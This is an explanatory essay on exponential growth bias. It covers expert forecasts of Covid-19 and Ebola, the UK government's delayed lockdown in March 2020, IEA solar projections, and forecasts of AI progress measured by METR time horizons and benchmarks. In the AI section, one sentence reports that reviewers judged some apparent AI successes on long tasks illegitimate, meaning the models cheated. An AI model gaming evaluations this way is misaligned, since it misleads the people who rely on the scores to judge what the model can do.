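Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and anyone in a listed profession could take part, including clinicians who may never have modelled an epidemic. The experts had little incentive to be accurate. They also gave their best estimate before their range, which tends to narrow the range and make people look more overconfident than they are. Recchia and colleagues point out that stricter selection would probably have produced better forecasts and widened the gap between experts and the public. Their comparison between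 the groups is therefore more reliable than any figure for how wrong experts are. Recchia and colleagues also assume that most of the experts did not run a model before answering. The survey measured the estimates specialists give on the spot. Officials and journalists sometimes ask for such estimates, but a scientific committee preparing advice for ministers would work differently.

### Disease modellers one week ahead

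Second waves and changes of policy are less likely to upset a forecast that covers only a few days. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey that McAndrew and Reich ran on 16 and 17 March 2020 with 18 American specialists in infectious disease modelling. The survey included questions about how many Covid-19 cases the United States would have reported by 22 March and by 29 March. McAndrew and Reich combined the answers into a single distribution for each date.

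| Reported US cases by | Range with an 80% chance, according to the modellers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2020 | 7,061–24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March 2020 | 10,500–81,500 | 139,061 |

Both outcomes were above the range. The count on 29 March also exceeded the largest figure that 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible. The modellers work with exponential growth for a living, and they were forecasting less than two weeks ahead.

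The modellers had accounted for compounding, however. The top of their combined range rises from 24,180 to 81,500 in a week, a doubling time of about four days. Reported cases doubled about every 3.4 days that week. At that speed, the top of the range for 29 March was between two and three days behind the reported count. A small error in the growth rate, or in the estimate of the count on the day of the survey, is enough to produce a gap of that size even if nobody neglects compounding.

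Reported cases also rise when a country tests more people, so a modeller could have predicted the spread of the virus correctly but misjudged how fast testing would expand. The survey had 18 participants and no published record of each person's reasoning, so its results cannot be used to separate these explanations. They do show that specialists' ranges were much too narrow and too low at a time when growth was close to exponential, which makes the survey better evidence of a problem among experts than the British survey.

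The modellers' forecast for the whole year was better. They gave an 80% probability to a range of 195,000 to 1.2 million American deaths in 2020, and the official count was 379,705. Exponential growth bias would instead make errors grow with the length of the forecast. But an epidemic does not grow exponentially for a whole year, so a one-year forecast depends mainly on how many people the virus will reach before something stops it. The modellers apparently judged that better than they judged the following week. Scientists in the US administration did worse, because the count passed the upper figure of 240,000 they announced on 31 March.

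### Ebola forecasts that were too high

Experts made the opposite error in the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, overestimating deaths. Recchia and colleagues summarise an analysis by Nadella and Swaminathan of the forecasts in the scientific literature, some by experts and some by models. Only 37% of the predictions fell between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths. Seven of the predictions were meant as best cases, and four of those were higher than the final toll.

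The band of 50% to 150% is stricter for high forecasts than for low ones. A forecast of half the actual deaths counts as a success, but one of twice the actual deaths counts as a failure. Some of the misses were therefore proportionally no worse than forecasts that passed. The result for the best-case forecasts does not depend on the band. More than half of them were too high, even though a best case is supposed to be about as low as the toll could plausibly go.

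A likely cause is that forecasters assumed early growth would continue. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that Ebola cases rose almost exponentially in some districts, including Margibi in Liberia and Bombali and Bo in Sierra Leone. Applying the growth rate of such a district to a whole region for several months would have produced an enormous figure. This fits Chowell and Viboud's warning that modellers too readily assume exponential growth.

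These forecasts do not prove that epidemiologists are free of the bias. Many came from mathematical models, which compound growth automatically, so those forecasts test the modelers' assumptions rather than their intuition. But the forecasts do show that experts do not always underestimate epidemics. Epidemiologists' forecasts were too high for Ebola and too low for Covid-19, so adding a fixed amount to every forecast would have made the Ebola forecasts worse.

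### What expertise changes

When people are given the growth rate and only have to compound it, those with training make the same kind of error as everyone else, but a smaller one. The main evidence comes from the economics students. Ciccione and colleagues also found that people who knew more mathematics extended noisy curves more accurately, but Levy and Tasoff found no relation between education and accuracy. General education may matter less than having a suitable method and recognizing when to use it.

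People with training can still err in either direction when they forecast a real process. A model does the compounding correctly, but someone has to choose the growth rate and decide when growth will slow, and small differences in those choices lead to large differences in the result. Cases that double every three days multiply by 1,024 in 30 days, while cases that double every four days multiply by 181. An expert who mistakes one of these doubling times for the other will be too high or too low by a factor of almost six, even without any bias.

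Much of experts' practical advantage over laypeople therefore comes from their tools, and it disappears when they don't use them. An official who asks a specialist for a quick opinion gets an answer close to those in the April 2020 survey. Asking for a model run avoids the arithmetical error in compounding, but the official then needs to ask what assumptions the model uses about how the growth ends.

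People can also know a subject well without being good at forecasting it. By early May 2020, the experts in McAndrew and Reich's surveys had a median forecast of 256,000 American deaths for the year, while forecasters on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make and compare predictions, had a median of 197,000. Both were too low, though the experts' forecast was closer. But the Metaculus forecasters appear to have done better than the experts on several other questions about the pandemic. Recchia and colleagues attribute good calibration in other fields to practice and feedback. Weather forecasters get both and tend to be well calibrated. Accountability may matter too. Mandel and Barnes studied more than 3,500 forecasts from intelligence analysts, who face heavy pressure to justify their judgements, and found that the analysts were underconfident.

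The experts officials hear from may not be the best calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how often they advised policy makers, consulted for government or business, and gave interviews. Those who did so more often were more overconfident in their predictions. Confident people may seek out such roles, or clients and journalists may prefer confident experts. Tetlock studied political forecasts, and nobody has run the same comparison on epidemiologists who sit on government committees. Recchia and colleagues consider those epidemiologists the most important group to study and the hardest to reach.

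## Government delay in the first weeks of Covid-19

The scientists who advised the British government in early 2020 kept minutes, and a public inquiry later questioned them and the politicians they advised. Nobody tested the scientists for exponential growth bias, but these records make it possible to trace the delays between infection and government action in one epidemic.

Tests detect some of the people who catch the virus. Modellers use the results to estimate how fast infections are doubling, scientists advise ministers, and ministers decide on measures, which reduce the number of new patients some weeks later. A mistake at any step can delay the response, and only some of those mistakes involve how people think about exponential growth.

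### From the first infections to the lockdown

The government's main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), chaired by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, but the government did little in the following month. In *Module 2 Report*, Baroness Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month". The governments of the four UK nations knew at the time that in the worst case the virus could infect up to 80% of the population.

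On 10 March, according to *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020), the scientists thought the UK had thousands of cases, perhaps 5,000 to 10,000, and was four to five weeks behind Italy. They proposed triggers for three measures, based on the cumulative number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care. People with symptoms would isolate at home when that number reached 100, which SAGE expected within ten days. The other two measures would start when it was between 100 and 300, which SAGE expected one to three weeks after the first measure. Whole households would then isolate, and people over 70 and other vulnerable people would keep away from others.

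The timetable lasted less than a week.

| Date in March 2020 | What SAGE believed | What SAGE advised | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000–10,000 cases in total | Wait for the intensive care triggers | |
| 12 | | | Told people with symptoms to isolate |
| 13 | More cases than expected | Household isolation as soon as practical | Ended community testing |
| 16 | 5,000–10,000 new cases a day, doubling every 5–6 days | More social distancing as soon as possible | Introduced advisory restrictions |
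| 18 | Doubling every 5–7 days | Close schools as soon as practicable | Announced school closures |
| 23 | Intensive care patients doubling every 3–4 days | High compliance needed | Imposed a lockdown |

According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), SAGE realised on 13 March that its modellers were using data five to seven days old, so the epidemic was further along than it had thought. Community testing ended the same day, to speed up testing in hospitals. The official count, which stood at 590 cases and 10 deaths on 12 March, had already been a poor guide to the epidemic.

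Growth at the rate SAGE assumed cannot explain the jump in its estimates between 10 and 16 March. If 10,000 people had caught the virus by 10 March and the total was doubling every five days, there would have been about 3,200 new infections a day on 16 March, but SAGE's new estimate was 5,000 to 10,000. SAGE must have missed many infections or underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and it probably did both.

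The modellers also did not know how many critical care beds the National Health Service (NHS) had. SAGE was still asking the NHS for this figure on 13 March, and without it nobody could say how many doublings away the hospitals were from running out of beds. SAGE had the figure by 16 March, and *SAGE 16 minutes* list critical care capacity among the reasons for the change in advice.

The intensive care triggers would have worked badly. *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) give 87 intensive care cases for 17 March. If that figure was cumulative, the count had not reached even the first trigger, although the government had already introduced all three measures. Patients reach intensive care well after they catch the virus, so intensive care cases are a lagging indicator that rises only once the harm is under way.

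SAGE also estimated that up to three weeks could pass between the triggers, but a count that doubles every five to seven days takes only 8 to 11 days to rise from 100 to 300. Three weeks implies a doubling time of about 13 days. SAGE may have expected home isolation to slow the epidemic in the meantime. Otherwise, the scientists underestimated how fast the count would grow, an error in the same direction as exponential growth bias.

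### The wrong doubling time

Officials began with a doubling time that was too long. The government's forecasts initially assumed five days, according to *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020). Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist on SAGE, told Peston on 17 March that the new estimate was 4.3 days. SAGE still recorded five to seven days as reasonable on 18 March. It did not put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days until 23 March (*SAGE 18 minutes*, 2020). On 27 March the cabinet minister Michael Gove announced the same figure for cases.

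The public case count had pointed to a shorter doubling time all along. It rose from 590 on 12 March to 1,950 on 17 March, doubling about every three days. SAGE had good reasons to distrust this count, since it depended on who got tested, but SAGE recorded the 1,950 cases in the same minutes as the doubling time of five to seven days.

An error of this size matters because measures take so long to show an effect. SAGE expected a delay of two to three weeks. In two weeks, a count that doubles every six days grows fivefold, and one that doubles every three days grows 25-fold. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, point to both difficulties, the fast doubling and the slow effect of measures.

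The effect of the wrong estimate on the government's timing is harder to establish. Vallance told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice in mid-March because the doubling time had turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. SAGE's minutes of 16 and 18 March do not contain the three-day figure, though its modelling subgroup may have seen it before SAGE recorded it. SAGE called for urgent action on 16 March, when its minutes still gave a doubling time of five to six days. The slow estimate may have made the scientists complacent earlier in the month, but it did not prevent them from changing their minds.

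### What a week was worth

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the government should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier. Modelling suggests that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. The British Medical Association, which took part in the Inquiry, puts this at 48% of the total in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. The Inquiry concluded that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Given the situation by 23 March, it rejected the argument that the lockdown itself was a mistake.

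Teichman and Zamir cite two American estimates. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a model of transmission within and between counties to reported cases and deaths, then reran it with the same reductions in transmission a week earlier. In the rerun, the country had 52.6% fewer reported infections and 49.4% fewer reported deaths by 3 May 2020.

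*Effect of Timing of and Adherence to Social Distancing Measures* (Alagoz, Sethi and colleagues, 2020) simulated the epidemic in New York City up to 31 May. In the simulation, the city had 203,261 cases when social distancing began at the actual time, 41,366 when it began a week earlier, and 1,407,600 when it began a week later. Starting a week earlier therefore divided the total by about five, and starting a week later multiplied it by about seven, which is about what one would expect if cases double every two and a half to three days.

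All of these estimates assume that the measures would have worked as well a week earlier. But people's compliance depends partly on the danger they see around them. Britain had recorded ten deaths by 12 March, and a stay-at-home order then might have met more resistance than the one issued on 23 March.

A model can also attribute to the measures the effects of caution that people would have shown anyway. By the weekend before the lockdown, the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had fallen by 80% to 90%, partly because of the advisory restrictions and probably partly because of fear. This error affects the New York estimate most, because New Yorkers would probably not have carried on as usual while confirmed cases climbed towards 1.4 million. If they had stayed at home voluntarily, another week's delay would have done less harm than the simulation suggests.

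Another criticism is that the count stops on 1 July, and some of the deaths avoided by then might have happened later in the year. On 13 March SAGE was unanimous that countries that completely suppressed the virus would have a second peak when they relaxed their measures. However, not all of the avoided deaths would have happened later, because the UK approved a vaccine in December 2020 and people who had avoided the virus until then could be vaccinated.

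These objections make the exact figures doubtful, but it remains implausible that waiting was harmless, since each week of delay left more people infected when the measures began. The Inquiry's estimate for England is also smaller than unchecked exponential growth would imply. If infections doubled every three days, locking down a week earlier would reduce later infections fivefold, while the Inquiry's figure is less than twofold. The advisory restrictions had presumably slowed the virus already, and an earlier lockdown could not have saved people who had caught it before 16 March.

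### The argument that bias caused the delay

Teichman and Zamir believe that governments systematically respond late to exponential growth, and they suggest two ways the bias could cause this. Officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may understand it but answer to voters who do not, and who would punish them for expensive measures against a problem that still looks small. The effect should be largest for new or rare risks, because neither officials nor voters have experience of them.

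Most of Teichman and Zamir's Covid-19 examples are American. President Trump repeatedly pointed to the low number of confirmed cases. In New York, the mayor kept schools open until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. Teichman and Zamir also cite a survey in which Americans remembered coronavirus counts as rising in almost a straight line, which supports their argument about voters.

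The article's abstract states that the bias "explains the systematically delayed legal response" to the pandemic. In the article itself, Teichman and Zamir write that strong causal claims about the bias's effect on policy are impossible, that their examples are only consistent with the hypothesis, and that the bias is clearly not the only cause in any of them. Their evidence supports this weaker claim, not the one in the abstract, because they chose cases in which governments were late, and governments can be late for many reasons. They do not compare these cases with slow responses to problems that grow linearly, or with governments that acted early.

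British witnesses later gave more direct evidence. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that many people in government could not conceive how quickly exponential growth would turn the small numbers of mid-March into very large ones. He described this as a "relatively widespread lack of understanding", though he thought some people, including Prime Minister Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings, had seen where the epidemic was heading. Vallance said it was hard work to make sure Johnson had understood a graph. According to BBC News (2023), he also recalled a meeting of European science advisers at which one said his country's leader had enormous problems with exponential curves, and the others laughed because all their leaders had the same problem.

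This account is the best available evidence that the bias affected people in power. The two men who gave it watched the decisions happen and worked with growth curves every day. But they were speaking more than three years later, and they attributed the failure of understanding to the people they advised, although SAGE's own estimates in early March had also been wrong. Trouble with a graph also does not prove exponential growth bias, since someone who cannot read a chart may overestimate growth as well as underestimate it.

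### Other explanations

A lack of testing explains much of the delay up to 13 March. The Inquiry found that limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision makers from seeing how far the virus had spread, and that misleading assurances from the health department made this worse. Even an official without exponential growth bias, working from 590 confirmed cases, week-old data and a six-day doubling time, would have expected far too small an epidemic. The bias may have added to this error.

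Fear of public fatigue is a weaker explanation, at least for the days before the lockdown. The idea was that people would tire of restrictions, so the government should save them for when they would do most good. On 10 March SAGE wanted to balance a measure's effect against whether the public could keep it up for a long time. On 13 March, ten days before the lockdown, it noted that the evidence on this was weak and that the concern was no reason to delay. Three days later it decided to base its advice on the NHS's needs and the modelling, despite the limited evidence on compliance. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, criticises the lack of accountability for the advice on "behavioural fatigue". The idea could have continued to influence ministers after SAGE rejected it.

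The strategy also favoured waiting. Until mid-March the government meant to slow the virus and flatten the peak, not to stop the spread altogether. At the Inquiry, Whitty's questioner read from emails of 12 March in which scientists complained of "an obsession with not getting an autumn/winter epidemic later this year". People who believe that any early suppression will lead to a second wave can have a reason to wait even if they forecast the first wave correctly. According to the Inquiry, the government also failed to give SAGE clearly stated objectives, which made SAGE's advice less effective. The scientists had no clear objective from which to work out how late the government could act.

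Economic cost and motivated reasoning are harder to trace in the minutes of a scientific committee. Teichman and Zamir point out that the costs of a lockdown are immediate and easy to understand, while its benefits depend on a forecast. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants, can then distort that forecast. Teichman and Zamir suggest it as a reason why American conservatives were more likely than liberals to underestimate the spread of the virus. If that is right, exponential growth bias and reluctance to bear the economic cost are not entirely separate, because someone who dreads a lockdown has less reason to question a low forecast.

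By the weekend of 14 and 15 March, at least some people in Downing Street had a high forecast of deaths. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that they drew curves on whiteboards, one of which showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors if the virus spread without restrictions. The lockdown came about a week later. SAGE's minutes of 16 March mention more distancing but not a compulsory lockdown, and SAGE was unsure whether the measures under consideration would be enough. On 18 March it warned that reliable data on their effect would arrive too late to guide the next decision, and that if further measures were necessary, it would be better to take them early. Ministers who waited that week to see whether the advisory restrictions would work were therefore waiting for evidence that could not come in time. A person can understand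 compounding and still make that mistake by treating the decision as one that allows for trial and error.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The second wave is the nearest thing to a test of what caused the delay in March. By autumn 2020 the UK had far more testing, modellers knew the virus much better, and Whitty agreed at the Inquiry that officials by then fully understood what exponential growth meant. If missing data and misjudged growth had been the main causes of the delay in March, the response that autumn should have been much quicker.

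The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that England kept weak restrictions in place in autumn 2020 despite warnings. A short lockdown in late September or early October might have avoided the national one that began on 5 November. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week lockdown until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, political divisions led to four weeks of restrictions instead of the six advised. Scotland, by contrast, acted quickly with strict local measures, and cases there grew more gradually.

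This counts against any explanation that relies only on ignorance or bias in March, and favours cost and politics as explanations. Bias could still have contributed, because a minister can know what exponential growth is and yet underestimate it, as people did in experiments throughout the pandemic. The voters Teichman and Zamir describe may also have kept underestimating it.

Better evidence would record what officials expected at the time. Suppose each minister had received SAGE's estimates of current infections and the doubling time on 10 March, and had written down how many infections they expected two weeks later. A forecast well below the number implied by those estimates would have shown exponential growth bias. A forecast that matched the implied number but fell far short of the real one would have pointed to the lack of testing and the wrong doubling time. If a minister had expected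 a very large number and still preferred to wait, the reason would have to be cost, strategy or doubts about the public.

The recollections of Whitty and Vallance cannot replace such forecasts, because a minister who fails to see the danger may look much the same to an adviser as one who sees it but hesitates. On the available evidence, the bias probably contributed to the delay in March 2020, but there is no reliable way to estimate how many days it added. The wrong estimates had a larger documented role, and they came from specialists whose models calculated the compounding.

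## Expert forecasts of solar power and AI progress

In March 2020, forecasters had poor data and only a few weeks to work with. Energy analysts have had decades of good records and could correct their forecasts every year, yet for most of that time they expected solar power to stop accelerating. AI forecasters have a shorter record, but some of them knew the growth curve well, extended it correctly and still made forecasts that were too low.

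### Two decades of solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. The table compares three of its capacity projections, in gigawatts (GW), with what happened. Energy Bulletin reports the projection from 2000. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* gives the 2016 projection, which covers all renewable power, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the 2018 projection.

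| Year | What the IEA projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW of solar in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW |
| 2016 | Yearly renewable additions falling from 153 GW in 2015 to 131 GW in 2018 | Additions stayed above 153 GW |
| 2018 | Yearly solar additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | More than 300 GW added in 2023 |

The world had roughly 1 GW of solar capacity in 2000, so the first projection implied that capacity would double about every five years, but it actually doubled about every two years.

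The later projections went wrong in a different way. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest shipments, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at that level. Someone who neglects compounding would also predict this linear growth. But the 2016 and 2018 projections had additions falling, which neglect of compounding would not produce. After a record 153 GW in 2015, the IEA expected 148 GW in 2016, so its projection was already too low in the first year, when compounding would have had little effect.

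The IEA usually defends its scenarios by saying that they show what would follow from a given set of policies and are not predictions. A scenario limited to existing and announced policies will come out low if governments keep adding new ones. This is a fair defence of the baseline scenario, but pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios since 1993, which assumed stronger policies, vastly underestimated solar power. The defence is also weaker for the 2016 figures, which come from a market report that forecast only a few years ahead. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA advertising the *Outlook* as the most authoritative source of "energy-market analysis and projections", so readers have reason to plan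 around it.

The IEA's own corrections give a better idea of what it had missed. In 2021 it raised its forecast of that year's wind and solar additions to nearly 40% above the figure it had published in May 2020. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) explains that the IEA had expected the pandemic to disrupt construction severely, but the disruption mostly ended after one quarter. The biggest revision was a 45% increase in forecast growth for China, where more developers than expected were building without subsidies. The IEA's analysts had apparently expected growth to depend on subsidies for longer than it did, a mistake about costs and policy that even someone who understood compounding perfectly could have made.

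### How well simple extrapolation works

Solar panels no longer needed subsidies because their cost had been falling by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades. Economists call this pattern Moore's law, after the similar trend in computer chips. Wright's law relates the cost to experience instead:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If production grows exponentially at a rate g, the cost falls exponentially at a rate w × g, so the two laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ only when production stops growing exponentially.

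Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecasting method and applied it to historical data on 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the constant from the last m years and extends it. If the shocks are independent and have variance σ², the forecast error after τ years has variance

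σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated rate, which adds up every year. With five years of data, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. The full model also allows shocks to carry over from one year to the next. This method gives a range instead of a single line. A forecaster who follows the trend should expect to be too high about as often as too low, whereas the IEA's misses on solar power were nearly all in one direction.

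*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law and Moore's law on past data. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), researchers have tested both laws on about 60 technologies and found that they beat several alternatives. But technologies with long price records are probably the ones that succeeded, so these tests may overstate the accuracy of any method that assumes continued progress.

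The tests also concern costs, which don't have the ceiling that installed capacity has. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* calculates that solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by about 2036 at current growth rates, so their growth has to slow within about a decade. The IEA was right that solar power could not grow exponentially forever, but it expected the slowdown about twenty years too early.

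### The trends in AI

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Such a curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and k determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports a shorter horizon, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

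The growth of the time horizon has sped up. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's fit for models since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and by a factor of seven if it doubles every 129 days.

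The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest are estimates. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so cheating inflates the top of the scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that uncertainty about human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that applies equally to every model raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

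The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Both rates are exponential, but a forecaster who had extended the 2023 rate for two years would have predicted a 36-fold increase instead of about a sixfold one.

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 and reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. The index rises by points, so it has no doubling time.

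### Growth depends on the unit

A straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential curve on METR's time-horizon plot can describe the same progress. If the time horizon doubles each time the index rises by a fixed number of points, a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. With the index rising 14 points a year and the horizon doubling every 129 days, each doubling corresponds to about five points. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend correctly by adding 14 points a year to the index, but adding a fixed number of hours a year to the time horizon would neglect compounding.

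Even within METR's measure, equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth in the time horizon may come from models crossing this range.

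The choice of task also matters. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without writing out their reasoning. On that measure, leading models such as GPT-5.5 could handle questions that take people about three minutes, and this time limit had doubled only about once a year since 2019.

An exponential forecast for a percentage score soon becomes impossible, because the score cannot exceed 100%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, so it cannot double again. When scores on a benchmark level off near 100%, forecasters may be unable to tell from them whether the models have stopped improving.

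A low forecast can be identified as exponential growth bias only if the quantity being forecast was growing exponentially. Many of the scored AI forecasts concern percentages, so those that were too low may reflect a different error.

### Forecasts from 2016 to 2023

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, but it solved 50%. Their forecast for a broad test of academic knowledge was much closer, at 57% against an actual score of 68%.

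The following year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the 169 participants as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

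According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. But some earlier forecasts held up better. In 2016, 352 AI scientists estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that their estimates had been "just right" overall. The survey covered a wide range of skills, so milestones reached earlier than forecast can offset those reached later. Forecasts about mathematics and language models were less likely to balance out, because progress was fastest in those areas.

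### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of whom were junior and convinced that powerful AI would come soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their predictions.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Latest value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
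| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

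These forecasters did not generally underestimate benchmark scores. Many had revised their expectations just before answering, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the software score to 71.7% and the mathematics score to 24%. Their errors on cybersecurity had different causes. Some failed to extend existing trends, and many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which it did.

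The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point. It grew 4.8-fold. These respondents were right to multiply, but their multiple was too small. Applying a yearly multiple to a one-year forecast involves no compounding, so neglect of compounding cannot explain their error.

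### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers.

| Group | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the horizon reaches eight hours |
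|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which meant that nearly all the growth experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

To grow from 1.5 hours to the forecast 3.4 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. That was METR's original estimate, so the typical expert apparently compounded correctly but used an old growth rate, a conclusion the institute does not draw. A doubling time of 129 days would give about six hours.

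The eight-hour forecasts are harder to explain. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. If it grew linearly, by 1.9 hours about every eight months, it would get there around September 2028. The superforecasters' answer matches the linear date, as one would expect from people who neglect compounding. But the experts' answer is later than the linear date, so many of them must have expected progress to slow or doubted that the benchmark would keep showing it. The comparison is rough because the two medians may come from different people and the questions were not worded identically.

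### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared many groups' forecasts with what had happened since early 2025. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

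Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025, and his forecasts were among the faster ones. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October, while most forecasters expected about three.

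Forecasters in nearly every group underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

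Company leaders' accuracy in Todd's ranking does not mean they understand growth curves better, because they can see unreleased models and partly control how much their companies spend. They also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. By spring 2026, they also expected AI to reach the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts did. Todd's account of who was slowest applies to the forecasts he scored and may not apply to the same people now.

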